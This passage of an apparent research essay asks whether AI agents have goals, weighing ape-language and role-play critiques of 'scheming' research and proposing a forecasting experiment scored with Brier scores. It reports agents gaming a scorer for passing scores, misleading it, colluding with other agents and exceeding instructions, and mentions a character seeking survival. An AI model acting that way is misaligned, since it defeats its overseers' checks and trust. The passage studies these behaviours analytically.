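A fuller mechanistic account would have allowed better predictions. An observer who knew that developers also train models by reinforcement learning could have expected some agents to seek a passing score without doing the task. Training might also explain why many agents that wanted to mislead the scorer about their actions seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. METR suggests this could be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning.

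Attributing goals to an AI system doesn't guarantee a good forecast of its behavior, because the attributed goal may be wrong. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that before she joined the investigation, she had wrongly assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and had not expected them to make sacrifices for one another.

### Chimpanzees and role play

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. According to the paper, the ape researchers attributed human traits to apes too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

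In a famous anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she had invented a name for it, but she could have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of his signs copied ones his teachers had just made. Similarly, someone who reads a striking passage from an AI agent's reasoning, but not the thousands of ordinary passages around it, may think the agent has a plan.

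Murray Shanahan and two colleagues offer another way to avoid reading too much into such passages. They proposed in 2023 that a chatbot plays a character based on the prompt and the conversation. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person chooses an object at the start, but a model may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. On this view, an agent that writes about tricking a scorer may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Some messages in the Hugging Face case do sound like fiction, such as one in which an agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

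The ape comparison is a good reason to distrust isolated quotations, but it is a weaker objection to the figures from the AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues also work, because those figures count completed acts and compare several models. The criticism partly applies to METR's findings. METR's figures show how many agents joined the attack, but its explanation of why they joined relies on selected passages. Still, its investigators did not simply choose the most alarming interpretation, as Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

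The criticism also applies more to scheming than to goal-directedness. To show that an agent is scheming, researchers need evidence that it has a goal its developers did not intend and is hiding it, but to show that it is goal-directed, they only need to show that a goal predicts what it does. A reader commenting on Cotra's post suggests that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description of agents that were just trying very hard to complete their task. On that reading, the agents were not scheming but still had a strong goal.

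People still need to predict a model's behavior even if it is only playing a role. Shanahan and his colleagues themselves warned that a model playing a character that wants to survive could do real harm if it had access to tools. An observer who knows the role can predict the model's behavior by asking what the character wants. Role play and a stable goal lead to different predictions only when the role changes. A new prompt that casts the agent differently should change what it pursues if it is playing a role, whereas an agent with a stable goal should find new ways to pursue the same outcome.

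The behavior of current AI systems gives mixed evidence about goals. The consistent ranking of models in the block tasks suggests stable tendencies, but encouragement also had an effect, which shows that prompts matter too. In the Hugging Face case, role play may explain the agents' sacrifices better than a goal of passing their own tasks, because agents that joined a team could have been acting as loyal members. Training them to collaborate could have had the same effect.

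An observer also cannot infer a model's goals by imagining a person in its place. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models chose different goals from people when they had to set their own. Even Centaur, which its developers had trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, matched people's choices poorly.

### Scoring people's forecasts

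The experiments on wording measured people's opinions of AI, so they can't show whose opinions were more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers could ask people to forecast what a real agent will do. All participants would see the same task, instructions and tools. One group would also read a mechanistic account of the agent ("it repeatedly predicts the next token"), another a mentalistic account ("it is trying to get the program working"), and a third a neutral one ("it is software that repairs programs"). All participants would then estimate the probability that the agent will exceed its instructions, and the researchers would compare these estimates with how often it did so over many runs.

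The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the agent exceeds its instructions with probability *p* and someone forecasts *f*, the average score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is unavoidable, because even someone who knows the exact rate can't tell which runs will go wrong. The other term is the cost of an inaccurate forecast. For an agent that exceeds its instructions in 30% of runs, close to the rate for GPT-6 Astra in the simulated attacks, the scores are:

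| Forecast | Unavoidable part | Cost of the error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

People forecast less accurately when they say 5% because the agent "only predicts tokens" or 60% because it seems determined to succeed.

A group's average Brier score also depends on how much its members disagree. Suppose forecasts average 30% in the neutral group, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and 20% in the mechanistic group, with a standard deviation of 15. The neutral group's average score is 0.21 + 0.25² = 0.27. The mechanistic group's is 0.21 + 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.24, which is better even though its forecasts are too low on average. Researchers would therefore need to report each group's average forecast as well as its Brier score, or they could miss under-attribution.

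They would also need tasks in which agents do less than a determined person would. If the agent overstepped its limits in every task, any description that led people to expect more overstepping would appear to make them more accurate. Tasks like measuring the blocks would correct for this, since readers of the mentalistic account might expect the agent to persist more than it does.

The experiment would be feasible. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' averages, and about 400 per group would give the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The agent would also need to be run many times. The 95% confidence interval around a rate of 30% is about 9 points either way with 100 runs and about 3 points with 1,000.

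Some questions should distinguish between possible goals, since Cotra's mistake was about which goal the agents had. For example, participants could forecast whether an agent that has found the answer to its task will submit it immediately or first investigate how the scorer works. People who think the agent wants the answer should expect it to submit immediately, while those who think it wants a passing score should expect it to investigate first if it doubts the scorer will accept the answer.
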